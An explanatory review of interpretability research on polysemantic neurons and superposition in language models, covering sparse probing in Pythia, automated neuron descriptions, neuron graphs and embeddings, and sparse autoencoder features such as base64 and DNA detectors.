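Neuron A is twice as active on "credit card" as on "social security", so any activation threshold that includes "social security" also includes "credit card". The other two neurons have the same problem with different phrases. But only "social security" activates all three neurons, and only its activations sum to more than 5. A ReLU neuron in a later layer that adds the three activations with a bias of −5 would output 1 on "social security" and 0 on every other phrase in the table.

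The scheme depends on few other phrases activating the three neurons together. If another phrase activated A and B at 3 each, its sum would also be 6. The scheme also depends on no two of the phrases ending at the same token. "Credit card" and "blood pressure" would together give a sum of 8, but two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token. That is why Gurnee and colleagues consider n-grams unusually well suited to sharing neurons. Each phrase is also either present or absent, so the model doesn't have to distinguish a weak signal for one phrase from a strong signal for another.

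They believe this is the first example of superposition among neurons in a real large language model, and they show similar plots for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of the 1-billion-parameter model. The plots establish that the information is present and spread across a few mixed neurons, but two further steps in the argument are less certain.

Three neurons cannot show that a whole layer represents more features than it has neurons. The researchers therefore rely on a counting argument. GPT-3 has 5 million neurons and can probably recognise the names of more people than that, and a model also has many other phrases to recognise. This seems plausible, but it is an estimate of what models must represent, not a count of the features in a Pythia layer.

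Second, the model may not use the sum, even though researchers can compute it. Gurnee and colleagues ablated other neurons, such as those for French text and Go code, but report no such test for the phrase neurons. Researchers could fix the three neurons at their mean activations and check whether the model gets worse at predicting what follows "social security". If it didn't, the separation might be a by-product of something else, or other neurons might serve the same function.

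### Are these neurons better than random combinations?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the three neurons are special or whether almost any direction in a layer detects "social security". In layers 1 to 4 of the 1-billion-parameter model, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, making each new coordinate a random weighted sum of all the layer's neurons. They then compared the F1 scores of the 50 best single neurons with those of the 50 best random sums, averaged over five random matrices.

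The neurons did better than the random sums. For a typical phrase, between one and five neurons scored notably higher than the rest, although all 50 scored well. So the phrases correspond to individual neurons to some degree, even though the neurons also fire on unrelated phrases. The researchers think the test understates this correspondence, because the snippets may contain other clues to the phrase that would raise the random sums' scores.

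Gurnee and colleagues also added more neurons to the probe, and its loss fell steadily up to a certain number of neurons, then stopped improving. They suggest that this number might indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. The model could use more than the minimum needed to classify the snippets, since a larger gap between the phrase and everything else would leave later layers with less noise.

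### Superposition or composition?

A property that takes several neurons to predict may be a composition of simpler properties, as "living female soccer player" is. "Social security" might also be a composition.

Each of the three neurons already responds to the combination of "social" and "security". If one neuron instead responded to "social" as the previous token and another to "security" as the current one, their sum would still be highest when both words were present. But the first neuron would then be as active on "social media" as on "social security", and the three real neurons are much less active on such snippets.

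A subtler version, in which each neuron has one fairly broad role, is harder to exclude. One neuron might respond to government programmes, another to phrases about retirement and a third to legal terms, and "social security" would belong to all three groups. Reading the other inputs that activate each neuron can test this, and Gurnee and colleagues report that the phrase neurons they inspected respond to unrelated n-grams. This makes superposition the better explanation here, at least within one layer. They say they ignore combinations that models build up over several layers.

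Comparing models of different sizes can cause a similar confusion. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

### Two grammatical neurons

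The phrase neurons had higher recall than precision. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern when they probed for passive verbs with L8.N8915 (neuron 8,915 in layer 8 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model), which also responds to adjacent prepositions and to past participles that modify a noun.

This neuron's false positives are very different from those of neuron 111, because nearly all of them fit a description like "part of a passive construction". The mismatch may arise because the label marks only the verb, not the rest of the construction.

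One could test this description on phrases that contain "by" or a past participle but no passive. "By" in "she stood by the door" isn't part of a passive, so the neuron should be inactive there. "Gone" in "a man gone mad" is a past participle that modifies a noun but has no passive meaning. If the neuron were active on "gone", it would be responding to participles more generally. If it also responded to "by the door", that would be evidence against the single description.

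Gurnee and colleagues found the second neuron, L9.N7566 in the next layer, while probing for verbs, which it detected with high precision but low recall. It is active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, adjectival modifiers (such as "broken" in "a broken window"), past participles in certain grammatical roles, or plural main verbs. They note that this is almost the mirror image of L8.N8915.

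Most of these exceptions are verb forms that behave partly like adjectives or lack an active subject, but the plural main verbs don't fit this pattern. "Sing" in "they sing" is an ordinary active verb, and it looks the same as the infinitive in "to sing", on which one would expect the neuron to be most active. If this exception is real, the neuron's activation must depend on the sentence as well as the word form. Perhaps the neuron responds to verbs that depend on another verb, which would cover infinitives, but then one would expect singular main verbs to be an exception too.

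I would therefore not count either neuron as clearly polysemantic.

The first seems to follow one category that the label splits in two. The second may follow a category that nobody has described well yet. Gurnee and colleagues conclude more generally that we shouldn't expect a model to divide up language in ways familiar to people.

### Large weights and negative biases

The evidence so far concerns a few dozen neurons. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to assess whole layers, so they used an idealised example to work out how superposition would show up in the weights.

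Suppose that a model has to store n features in only two dimensions, and that exactly one feature is present at a time. It can place the features at equal distances around a circle of radius r. To read off a feature, it takes the dot product of the stored point with that feature's own point, adds a bias b and applies ReLU. The dot product is r² for the feature that is present and r² cos(2π/n) for its two neighbours on the circle. For the results to be exactly 1 and 0, we need

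$$r^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -r^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

With five features, r² is 1.447 and b is −0.447. The feature that is present gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, its neighbours give 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two give negative numbers, which ReLU turns into 0. With more features on the circle, the neighbours are closer together, and separating them takes larger weights and a more negative bias:

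| Features in two dimensions | Weight norm r | Bias b | Product of norm and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.69 |
| 20 | 4.52 | −19.43 | −87.83 |

The paper mistakenly gives the formula for the bias alone as the formula for the product. The correct product falls even faster as n grows, so the argument still holds.

Gurnee and colleagues computed the product of input weight norm and bias for every neuron in all seven models. Neurons in early layers stood out for their large norms and large negative biases. They infer that roughly the first quarter of the layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

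They rightly call this evidence suggestive. The example has one output unit per feature, so it describes how a model could unpack features from a crowded residual stream, not how features share neurons. They expect the two to occur together but don't show that they do. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. A neuron that detects "social security" needs a negative bias to stay inactive when only one of the words is present, even if it has no other role. If early layers mostly detect phrases, many of their neurons would have negative biases whether or not features share neurons.

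A later result makes the pattern even harder to interpret. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in several models trained from different random starting points. In two sizes of GPT-2 and in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, these neurons tended to have larger weights and more negative biases than others in the same layer. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, which the researchers regard as typical of monosemantic neurons.

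So one paper treats large weights with negative biases as a sign of superposition, and the other associates them with apparent monosemanticity. The two findings can both be true, because the first compares layers and the second compares neurons within a layer. The second also includes output weights in the norm. But one can't tell from a single neuron's weight norm and bias whether it has one role or many.

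### Limits and later evidence

All seven models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, and the largest is small by current standards. Gurnee and colleagues also used the first version of the Pythia suite, V0, which EleutherAI has since updated. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of a current Pythia model may therefore be unrelated to the neuron described here, so checking the result requires the V0 weights. The method can also miss relevant neurons, because a sparse probe may select only one of two neurons that carry the same information.

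Several later studies bear on these findings, though none retests the named neurons. The most relevant is the fifth post in *Fact Finding*, a Google DeepMind series on how language models recall facts (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). It concerns the claim that early layers merge tokens into phrases. The team took text from the Pile, recorded the residual stream at a token, and recorded it again after cutting the text down to the last few tokens. If early layers only process nearby tokens, the cut should not change the residual stream in those layers.

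With five tokens left, the two vectors were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, and the similarity declined gradually up to about layer 10. Keeping five tokens also preserved far more than keeping only the current one, even just after layer 0, so the early layers do use neighbouring tokens. But the similarity was below 1 from the start, so some information from further back is already present. The team calls this pattern a soft specialisation. It was strongest for tokens made of letters, many of which are fragments of longer words, and weaker for punctuation and common words such as "of". This fits the idea that merging tokens is a main function of early layers, but not that it is their only one.

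The merging may also take several layers. In the third post, Google DeepMind built a simplified model of how an athlete's sport is recalled from a two-token name, using five MLP layers, 2 to 6. A sparse probe covers one layer at a time, so it would capture only part of such a process.

A model similar to the one with neuron 111 may have a separate direction for "prime factors". Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the units of sparse autoencoders, lists a unit labelled as being about prime factors and multiples in mathematics. It comes from the residual stream of the 70-million-parameter Pythia trained on deduplicated data. We would expect such a unit if the model represents the phrase separately although its neurons don't. This is only a hint, because a language model wrote the label, this Pythia model is not the V0 one, and the unit reads the residual stream instead of the MLP neurons.

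*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites work by Voita and colleagues on OPT, another family of language models, which found neurons that respond to only a few specific n-grams. Larger OPT models had more of these neurons. This doesn't conflict with the Pythia results, because a model with more neurons can dedicate some to common phrases. But it does mean that an early-layer neuron that responds to a phrase isn't necessarily polysemantic.

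## What do surveys of neurons in GPT-2 and larger models show?

Gurnee and colleagues found their Pythia neurons by searching for particular properties, so we can't infer from them what a typical neuron does. Other researchers have surveyed whole layers or models, usually by having one language model describe the neurons of another.

### One explanation per neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 a few excerpts on which a neuron was highly active, along with the activation on every token, and it generated a short explanation. Given only this explanation and some excerpts, GPT-4 then estimated the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. A score of 1 means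 the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Suppose the scored text has ten tokens, two from chess games, two from recipes and six from elsewhere. The neuron's activation is 10 on the chess and recipe tokens and 0 on the rest. If the explanation mentions only chess, the estimates are right for eight of the ten tokens, but the correlation is 0.61. A broader explanation like "leisure activities" might produce an estimate of 10 on all four chess and recipe tokens and on three of the others, for a correlation of 0.53. Only an explanation that names both chess and recipes and nothing else would score 1, and GPT-4 had to fit all of a neuron's roles into one short description.

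A mixed neuron can still score well if only one of its roles appears in the scored text. The scoring used ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five random ones. The invented chess and recipe neuron from earlier would probably get a high score as a chess neuron, because its five top excerpts would all be about chess and the five random ones would be unlikely to include a recipe.

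OpenAI's announcement reports that over 1,000 neurons have explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations score poorly. The low scores don't show that the vast majority of neurons are polysemantic. OpenAI points out that a neuron could also represent a single concept that people have no word for. Some of the low scores are also due to the quality of GPT-4's explanations, which were worse than those of humans and scored higher after GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised them.

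A high score is also weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. Roughly 1,700 neurons, about 0.6% of the model's total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 of these in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation.

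On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations (the precision), and 50% of the strings that activated them fitted their explanations (the recall). The average F1 score was 0.56. Here the explanation is the predictor and the neuron is the target, the reverse of the Pythia experiments, in which the neuron was used to predict a label. Recall is therefore the more important number for mixed roles, because half the strings that activated these apparently well-explained neurons did not fit the explanations. One neuron, explained as responding to days of the week, also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for colour words, activated in a sentence about a woman who opens a bakery.

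The result shows that a score of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that a neuron has only the role in its explanation, but it doesn't show that half of the neurons have a second role. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the mismatches may be very weak activations, which weighting by activation would mostly remove. Others may occur because the explanation is too narrow for a single broad role.

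Huang and colleagues also explain how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. For example, an explanation might mention "2000" and "2001" when the neuron responds only to "2000". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" occurs in the scored text. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including it. An explanation that leaves out a rare second role can score well for the same reason. Among the 300 neurons, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so above 0.8 a higher score did not indicate a better explanation.

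In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers as GPT-4's explanations imply. They grouped neurons with similar explanations, such as those for locations, and gave the model a prompt like "The capital of Canada is". They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from a prompt naming a different country. If the neurons encode the location, the model should name the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons selected by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly selected neurons. Neurons selected because they were active on the relevant tokens and inactive on others had far more effect. So the layers contain sets of neurons with the expected effect, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor way of finding them.

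Researchers still use automatically scored explanations, partly because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) adds five scoring methods for dictionary features that take less compute. For mixed neurons, though, it was more useful to stop assuming that each neuron needs only one description.

### Separating a neuron's roles

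In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) replace the written explanation with a graph of the tokens that activate a neuron and the earlier tokens it needs as context. They find the token with the highest activation in each of the neuron's top activating examples, then keep only as much of the preceding text as it takes to preserve at least half of that activation. They replace each remaining token with a padding token to see which ones matter. They use a small language model to generate substitutes for the important tokens, and keep any that leave the activation above half its original value. Finally, they merge the shortened examples into a graph in which each path is a sequence that activates the neuron.

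If a neuron has several roles, its graph can split into pieces that share no tokens. One neuron's graph has three pieces: variations on the Dutch *de betrokken*, variations on the English "a fun, over the top", and the Swedish *kollegers berättigade*. These phrases share neither a language nor a subject, so this neuron is much like neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model.

Separate pieces don't always mean separate roles, however. The graphs match exact tokens, so two synonyms with no shared context would end up in different pieces. Foote and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to many seemingly unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a repeating sequence, such as "ab" after an earlier "ab". A list of these tokens would look mixed, but "repeated text" describes the neuron well.

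Foote and colleagues built graphs for all neurons in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. They built each graph from half of the neuron's top 20 examples and used the other half to test whether the graph predicted activations above half the maximum. The average F1 score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. They attribute the drop to later neurons responding to more abstract properties that exact tokens capture badly, so the lower scores aren't evidence of more mixing. The model uses SoLU, a nonlinearity designed to encourage neurons with a single role, and Foote and colleagues expect ordinary models to be harder to capture.

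Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, analyzes the vector a neuron receives rather than the text that token graphs use. He multiplies this vector coordinate by coordinate with the neuron's input weights and calls the result a neuron embedding. The sum of the embedding's coordinates, plus the bias, is the input to the nonlinearity, so the embedding records how each coordinate contributed to the activation.

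The worked example near the beginning had a neuron with input weights (1.5, 1, −0.5). Its neuron embedding is (3, 0, −0.5) for the citation vector (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, −0.5) for the HTTP vector (0, 2, 1). The citation activates the neuron through the first coordinate and the HTTP request through the second. The two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.04, which Foote would convert to a distance of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A weaker citation with the vector (1, 0, 1) has the embedding (1.5, 0, −0.5), at a distance of 0.01 from the first citation. With a distance threshold of 0.5, Foote's clustering algorithm would group the two citations together and put the HTTP request in a separate cluster.

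Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 small. He ran 10,000 texts through the model and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 examples with at least 75% of its maximum activation. The examples for one neuron in layer 7 formed six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Foote says GPT-2 small neurons quite commonly have several related but distinct behaviours. Another neuron had two roles, one with almost 50 times as many examples as the other. Someone who read 20 random examples would have about a two-thirds chance of missing the rarer role.

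Multiplying by the weights reduced the typical distance within a cluster from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the typical distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73.

Foote argues that the method is unlikely to introduce structure that the model doesn't have, since it uses only the model's own vectors and weights. But the result depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. In the worked example, rotating the stream so that the neuron's weights lay along the first axis would change the embeddings for the citation and the HTTP request to (2.5, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0, 0). These point in the same direction, so the neuron would appear to have one role, although the model would behave as before. The actual coordinates of GPT-2 small seem to give sensible clusters, but the number of clusters depends on the coordinates as well as the neuron. The examples also come only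 from the top quarter of the activation range, so the method as Foote used it would miss roles with weaker activations.

### Five descriptions for every neuron

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, went back to written descriptions but produced five for each neuron. They ranked excerpts of up to 512 tokens by the neuron's average activation and collected 1,000 from the top 1%. A separate model turned each excerpt into a vector representing its content, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into five groups. They then gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts in each group that activated the neuron most, with the most strongly activating tokens marked, and had it describe what the excerpts had in common.

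Every neuron gets five descriptions, even if it has only one role, so the number of descriptions can't show whether a neuron mixes roles. Kopf and colleagues instead measure how similar the five descriptions are to each other. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, nearly all of Gemini's descriptions mentioned units of time, and a researcher who hadn't seen them labelled the corresponding groups "time measurements". For another neuron, the researcher and Gemini each listed several topics, agreeing on US presidents and special occasions but not on the rest. This comparison covered only six cases, and the researcher was one of the paper's co-authors.

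Their main example is neuron 3,815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which was listed in OpenAI's data as possibly monosemantic. Its descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. This is weaker evidence of mixing than the three phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish. "A week" and "two weeks" are both quantities, so a neuron could respond to articles and numbers for the same reason. People who write about their experiences also often say how long something took. One would have to check whether the neuron is also active on indefinite articles unrelated to amounts or personal stories.

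Kopf and colleagues tested each description by generating new texts that fit it and comparing the neuron's activations on these texts with its activations on control texts. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control text does, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC of the best of five | Average AUC of all five |
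|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Random descriptions from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's single description | – | 0.64 |

The best PRISM description is clearly better than OpenAI's, but some of this advantage comes from having five attempts. The best of five descriptions taken from other neurons still reaches an AUC of 0.65. If a neuron had five roles and PRISM described them all correctly, the average AUC should be high too, but it is about the same as that of OpenAI's single description. Most likely, PRISM usually finds one or two good descriptions and several poor ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta, the best description had an AUC of 0.71 and the average was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

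Ranking excerpts by average activation also favours neurons that respond to the general subject of a text. A neuron that responds to a single phrase, as many early neurons do, would be strongly active on only a few of an excerpt's 512 tokens. Kopf and colleagues found no consistent increase or decrease in polysemanticity from early to late layers, but their method might be less suited to early layers.

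### Neurons that recur in several models

In their work on universal neurons, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for neurons that are probably not polysemantic, whereas the surveys above looked for signs of mixing. They took five separately trained GPT-2 models and measured how strongly the activations of neurons in different models were correlated over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. Most of these had a clear interpretation, and many belonged to recognisable families, such as neurons for a particular token or a position in the text.

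A neuron's recurrence across models is indirect evidence that it has a single role. If training combined unrelated features more or less at random, two models would be unlikely to end up with the same combination, whereas a feature important enough to have its own neuron could get one in every model. A neuron without a counterpart may still have a single role, which another model spreads over several neurons or splits differently. The share of neurons with one role could therefore be higher than the 1% to 5% that recur in these models.

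### Larger models

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita et al., 2023) surveyed the OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters, using only whether each neuron was active on a token. This suits OPT because its neurons use ReLU. As mentioned above, the larger models had more n-gram neurons, and the difference was greater for sequences of two or three tokens than for single tokens. In each layer, these neurons mostly covered sequences that neurons in earlier layers had not.

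Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose activity depends on a token's position in the text. They ran texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics exercises and computer code through the models, and calculated the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron was active. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two are independent and one bit if, for example, the neuron is always active in the first half of every text and never in the second. They classed neurons with mutual information above 0.05 as positional.

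These neurons could easily mislead someone who reads their top activating examples. A neuron that is active only on the first few tokens of a text would have examples from Wikipedia, mathematics and code that share only their position in the text. It would look polysemantic even though it responds to one simple property, and neither token graphs nor topic clusters would reveal the mistake.

The Llama models need a different treatment because their gated neurons can have large positive or large negative activations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published separate descriptions of the positive and negative activations of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A Llama neuron could respond to one property with positive activations and to an unrelated one with negative activations, which is hardly possible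 in GPT-2. Each half might then be easy to describe even though the neuron has two roles.

Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write this many descriptions cheaply. They report that its descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. That is an improvement on GPT-4's results for GPT-2 XL, but automated metrics can miss a neuron's rare second role, whoever writes the description.

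*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, allows several descriptions per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. GPT-4o writes broad explanations from a neuron's top activating examples and splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o revises one description per group up to five times, using feedback on how well each version predicts the neuron's activations. The revisions raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, to between 0.39 and 0.66.

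On average, the procedure found 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in the Llama layers and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. These averages cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model, which is 1.4% of a layer in Llama. Neurons that are active more often have more opportunity to show several roles. Liu and colleagues also selected only high activations, so their counts leave out anything a neuron does when its activation is negative.

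The bigger problem is that the groups are groups of descriptions, and different descriptions can refer to the same role. The paper gives details for several neurons in layer 5 of Llama. The last column of this table suggests a single description where one seems possible:

| Neuron | Descriptions from NeuronScope | Possible single role |
|---|---|---|
| 2,941 | Common words with altered spelling; irregular strings of letters; unusual runs of vowels or consonants | Unusual spelling |
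| 6,025 | Fields that code accesses; keywords such as "Select" and "fields"; function names and parameters | Code that requests particular data |
| 10,873 | Parts of web domain names; brand names made of joined words; programming terms in camel case | Words joined without spaces |
| 12,085 | The word "Rolla"; towns known for an institution; any town in the world | College towns |
| 8,893 | "#" before comments in Python; "+" before new lines in a code comparison; faulty code; unfinished code | None narrower than "code" |

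Liu and colleagues also include a description of neuron 12,085 made with Transluce's method. It lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, all American towns with a state university. It is more precise than NeuronScope's three descriptions, one of which covers every town in the world and so makes the other two redundant.

Of the neurons in the table, neuron 8,893 is the best candidate for a mixed neuron, and it shows that the procedure can also miss roles. GPT-4o first described it as responding to words like "calculate" and "compute". Two of the conditions GPT-4o split off were about calculation, but none of the six final descriptions mentions it. Three of the six are about comments or the "#" symbol. The clustering kept several versions of one role and lost the role that differed most from the others.

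## How do neurons compare with dictionary features in a one-layer transformer?

The surveys above describe individual neurons, but Bricken and colleagues looked for different units in the MLP layer. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the 512 neurons in their one-layer transformer, then compared some of the resulting dictionary features with the neurons most similar to them.

Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages from the Pile through the transformer and kept the neuron activations at 250 tokens from each passage, which gave 10 billion vectors. They trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion of these. The autoencoders ranged from 512 to 131,072 units, but most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 units, eight for every neuron. Of these, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a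 million. The researchers excluded both groups, which left 3,636 units.

Each dictionary feature's name gives its transformer, dictionary and unit, so A/1/2357 is unit 2,357 in dictionary 1 of transformer A. A/neurons/470 is an ordinary neuron of transformer A. Transformer B is a copy of transformer A trained from a different random starting point.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer

Let $x$ be the vector of all 512 neuron activations at one token. The autoencoder approximates it as

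$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of dictionary feature $i$ in neuron space, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation. Each direction has one coefficient per neuron and a length of 1. The encoder computes the activations with a linear map and a ReLU:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i$$

Training minimises the average over all tokens of

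$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder does best when it rebuilds each vector from a few active units. If directions could have any length, the autoencoder could evade the second term by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

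An invented layer with two neurons shows how this can separate mixed roles. Suppose that the neurons have these activations on three kinds of text:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 3 | 4 |
| HTML | 3 | 0 |
| File names | 0 | 4 |

Neuron 1 is equally active on base64 and HTML, and neuron 2 is equally active on base64 and file names. An autoencoder with three units could use the direction (1, 0) for HTML, (0, 1) for file names and (0.6, 0.8) for base64. On a base64 token, the base64 unit alone can rebuild (3, 4) with an activation of 5. The other two units could rebuild the same vector with activations of 3 and 4, but these activations sum to 7, so the penalty is higher.

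The encoder has to compute these activations from the neurons. With $b = 0$, the base64 unit could have encoder weights (5/3, 5/4) and a bias of −5, which gives 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 on base64 and 5 − 5 = 0 on the other two kinds of text. The HTML unit could have encoder weights (1, −0.75) and no bias, so that neuron 2 cancels neuron 1 on base64. These weights differ from the unit's direction, (1, 0), because the encoder must rule out base64 to detect HTML, while the direction only represents what HTML contributes to the layer. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ for this reason, and found that units with similar directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart than the directions did.

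Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder to more powerful algorithms for finding sparse decompositions, partly because it can handle billions of examples and partly because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the transformer itself cannot access. The encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it can detect roughly the same features as another layer could.

### From directions to predictions

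The autoencoder learns from the neuron activations and not from the transformer's predictions, so the predictions can serve as a separate check on whether the transformer uses a dictionary feature.

This is easiest in a one-layer model, where each neuron's effect on the logits is nearly linear. A dictionary feature's logit weights are then just the neurons' logit weights, multiplied by the coefficients of its direction and added up. The invented layer might have these:

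| Next token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Base64 feature (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Qg" (a base64 fragment) | +1 | +1 | +1.4 |
| "div" (common in HTML) | +2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| ".txt" | −2 | +1.5 | 0 |

Neuron 1 mostly promotes "div" and neuron 2 mostly promotes ".txt". Someone who looked at the tokens either neuron promotes would be unlikely to think of base64. But when both neurons are active in the right proportion, their effects on "div" and ".txt" cancel, and together they promote only "Qg".

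The cancellation works only for base64. In HTML text, neuron 1 has an activation of 3 and raises "Qg" by 3, although a base64 fragment is unlikely to follow. Bricken and colleagues call such effects interference and suspect the model would do better without them, but it can't avoid them when features share neurons.

### The base64 feature and neuron 470

Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as images, as plain text. It splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters: the upper-case and lower-case letters, the digits, "+" and "/". The result looks like a random string.

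The dictionary feature A/1/2357 is quite specific to base64 strings, judging by random examples from each part of its activation range. Most of its logit weights are near zero, but it strongly promotes a smaller group of tokens typical of base64. The two groups aren't sharply separated, because many base64 fragments also occur in other text. For example, the token "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French.

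Bricken and colleagues correlated the activations of feature A/1/2357 with those of every neuron to find the most similar one. The highest correlation was only 0.18, with neuron 470. This neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels, parts of URLs and other text. It promotes base64 tokens somewhat and other tokens much more, especially the endings of file names.

A neuron whose correlation with the base64 feature is only 0.18 could still be active on every base64 token. Suppose that 10,000 tokens include 20 base64 tokens, and that the dictionary feature is active on only those 20, while a neuron is active on the same 20 and on 580 others. If each is simply on or off, their correlation is 0.18. The real neuron may respond to base64 less reliably than that. In either case, its activation is a poor guide to whether the text is base64, which fits the conclusion of Bricken and colleagues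 that it helps to represent base64 while largely doing other things.

However, neuron 470 may have one broad role rather than several unrelated ones. Code, HTML, URLs and base64 are all text written for computers, and base64 strings often appear inside web pages and source files. The neuron for several non-English languages may also have one broad role. The comparison still shows that the layer contains a direction far more specific to base64 than the neuron closest to it.

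The dictionary feature has a correlation of only 0.38 with the automatic test for base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings. Hexadecimal uses only the digits and the letters A to F, all of which also occur in base64. For example, random base64 would produce the hexadecimal string "7F3" with probability $(1/64)^3$, about one in 262,000. If the string's probability in the corpus is one in ten million, the test counts it as base64. The autoencoder has a separate unit for such strings, A/1/3817.

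In the example with 10,000 tokens, suppose the test flags the 20 base64 tokens and 80 hexadecimal ones. A dictionary feature that was active on only the 20 base64 tokens would then have a correlation of just 0.45 with the test. A fairer test could compare how likely a string is in each notation. For example, random hexadecimal is 64 times as likely as random base64 to produce "7F3", because hexadecimal has 16 characters and base64 has 64.

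The test is probably only part of the reason for the low correlation. A/1/2357 also doesn't activate on some real base64, including single-digit tokens. Other dictionary features are active on that text.

### DNA and Arabic script

The test for DNA sequences is a better match for its dictionary feature, A/1/2937, with a correlation of 0.8. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. Bricken and colleagues also read examples where the test and the feature disagreed, and in all but two the feature was active on DNA that the test had missed.

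One disagreement involves the string "5'-TCT", where "5'" is the conventional label for one end of a DNA strand. The feature is active on the punctuation before "TCT". This punctuation isn't DNA, but it indicates that DNA will follow. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that came next. "DNA is coming" therefore describes this feature at least as well as "this is DNA".

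Neuron 67 is the most correlated with the DNA feature, but DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of the text that activates it. Neuron 227 has the largest coefficient in the feature's direction, but none of its top activating examples contain DNA. Bricken and colleagues consider correlation the more reliable way to find a similar neuron. In earlier experiments, it occasionally identified a good match that the coefficients missed, perhaps because some neurons have larger activations than others.

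The contrast is greater for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 81% of the tokens on which feature A/1/3450 is active. Among the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, Arabic appears only once, for a neuron whose other examples are English except for one in Cyrillic. The neurons' top examples therefore give almost no evidence that the layer represents Arabic.

The dictionary has separate features for Arabic and Hebrew script, but the neuron most correlated with each is neuron 489, discussed earlier, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Its correlation with the Hebrew feature, A/1/416, is only 0.1.

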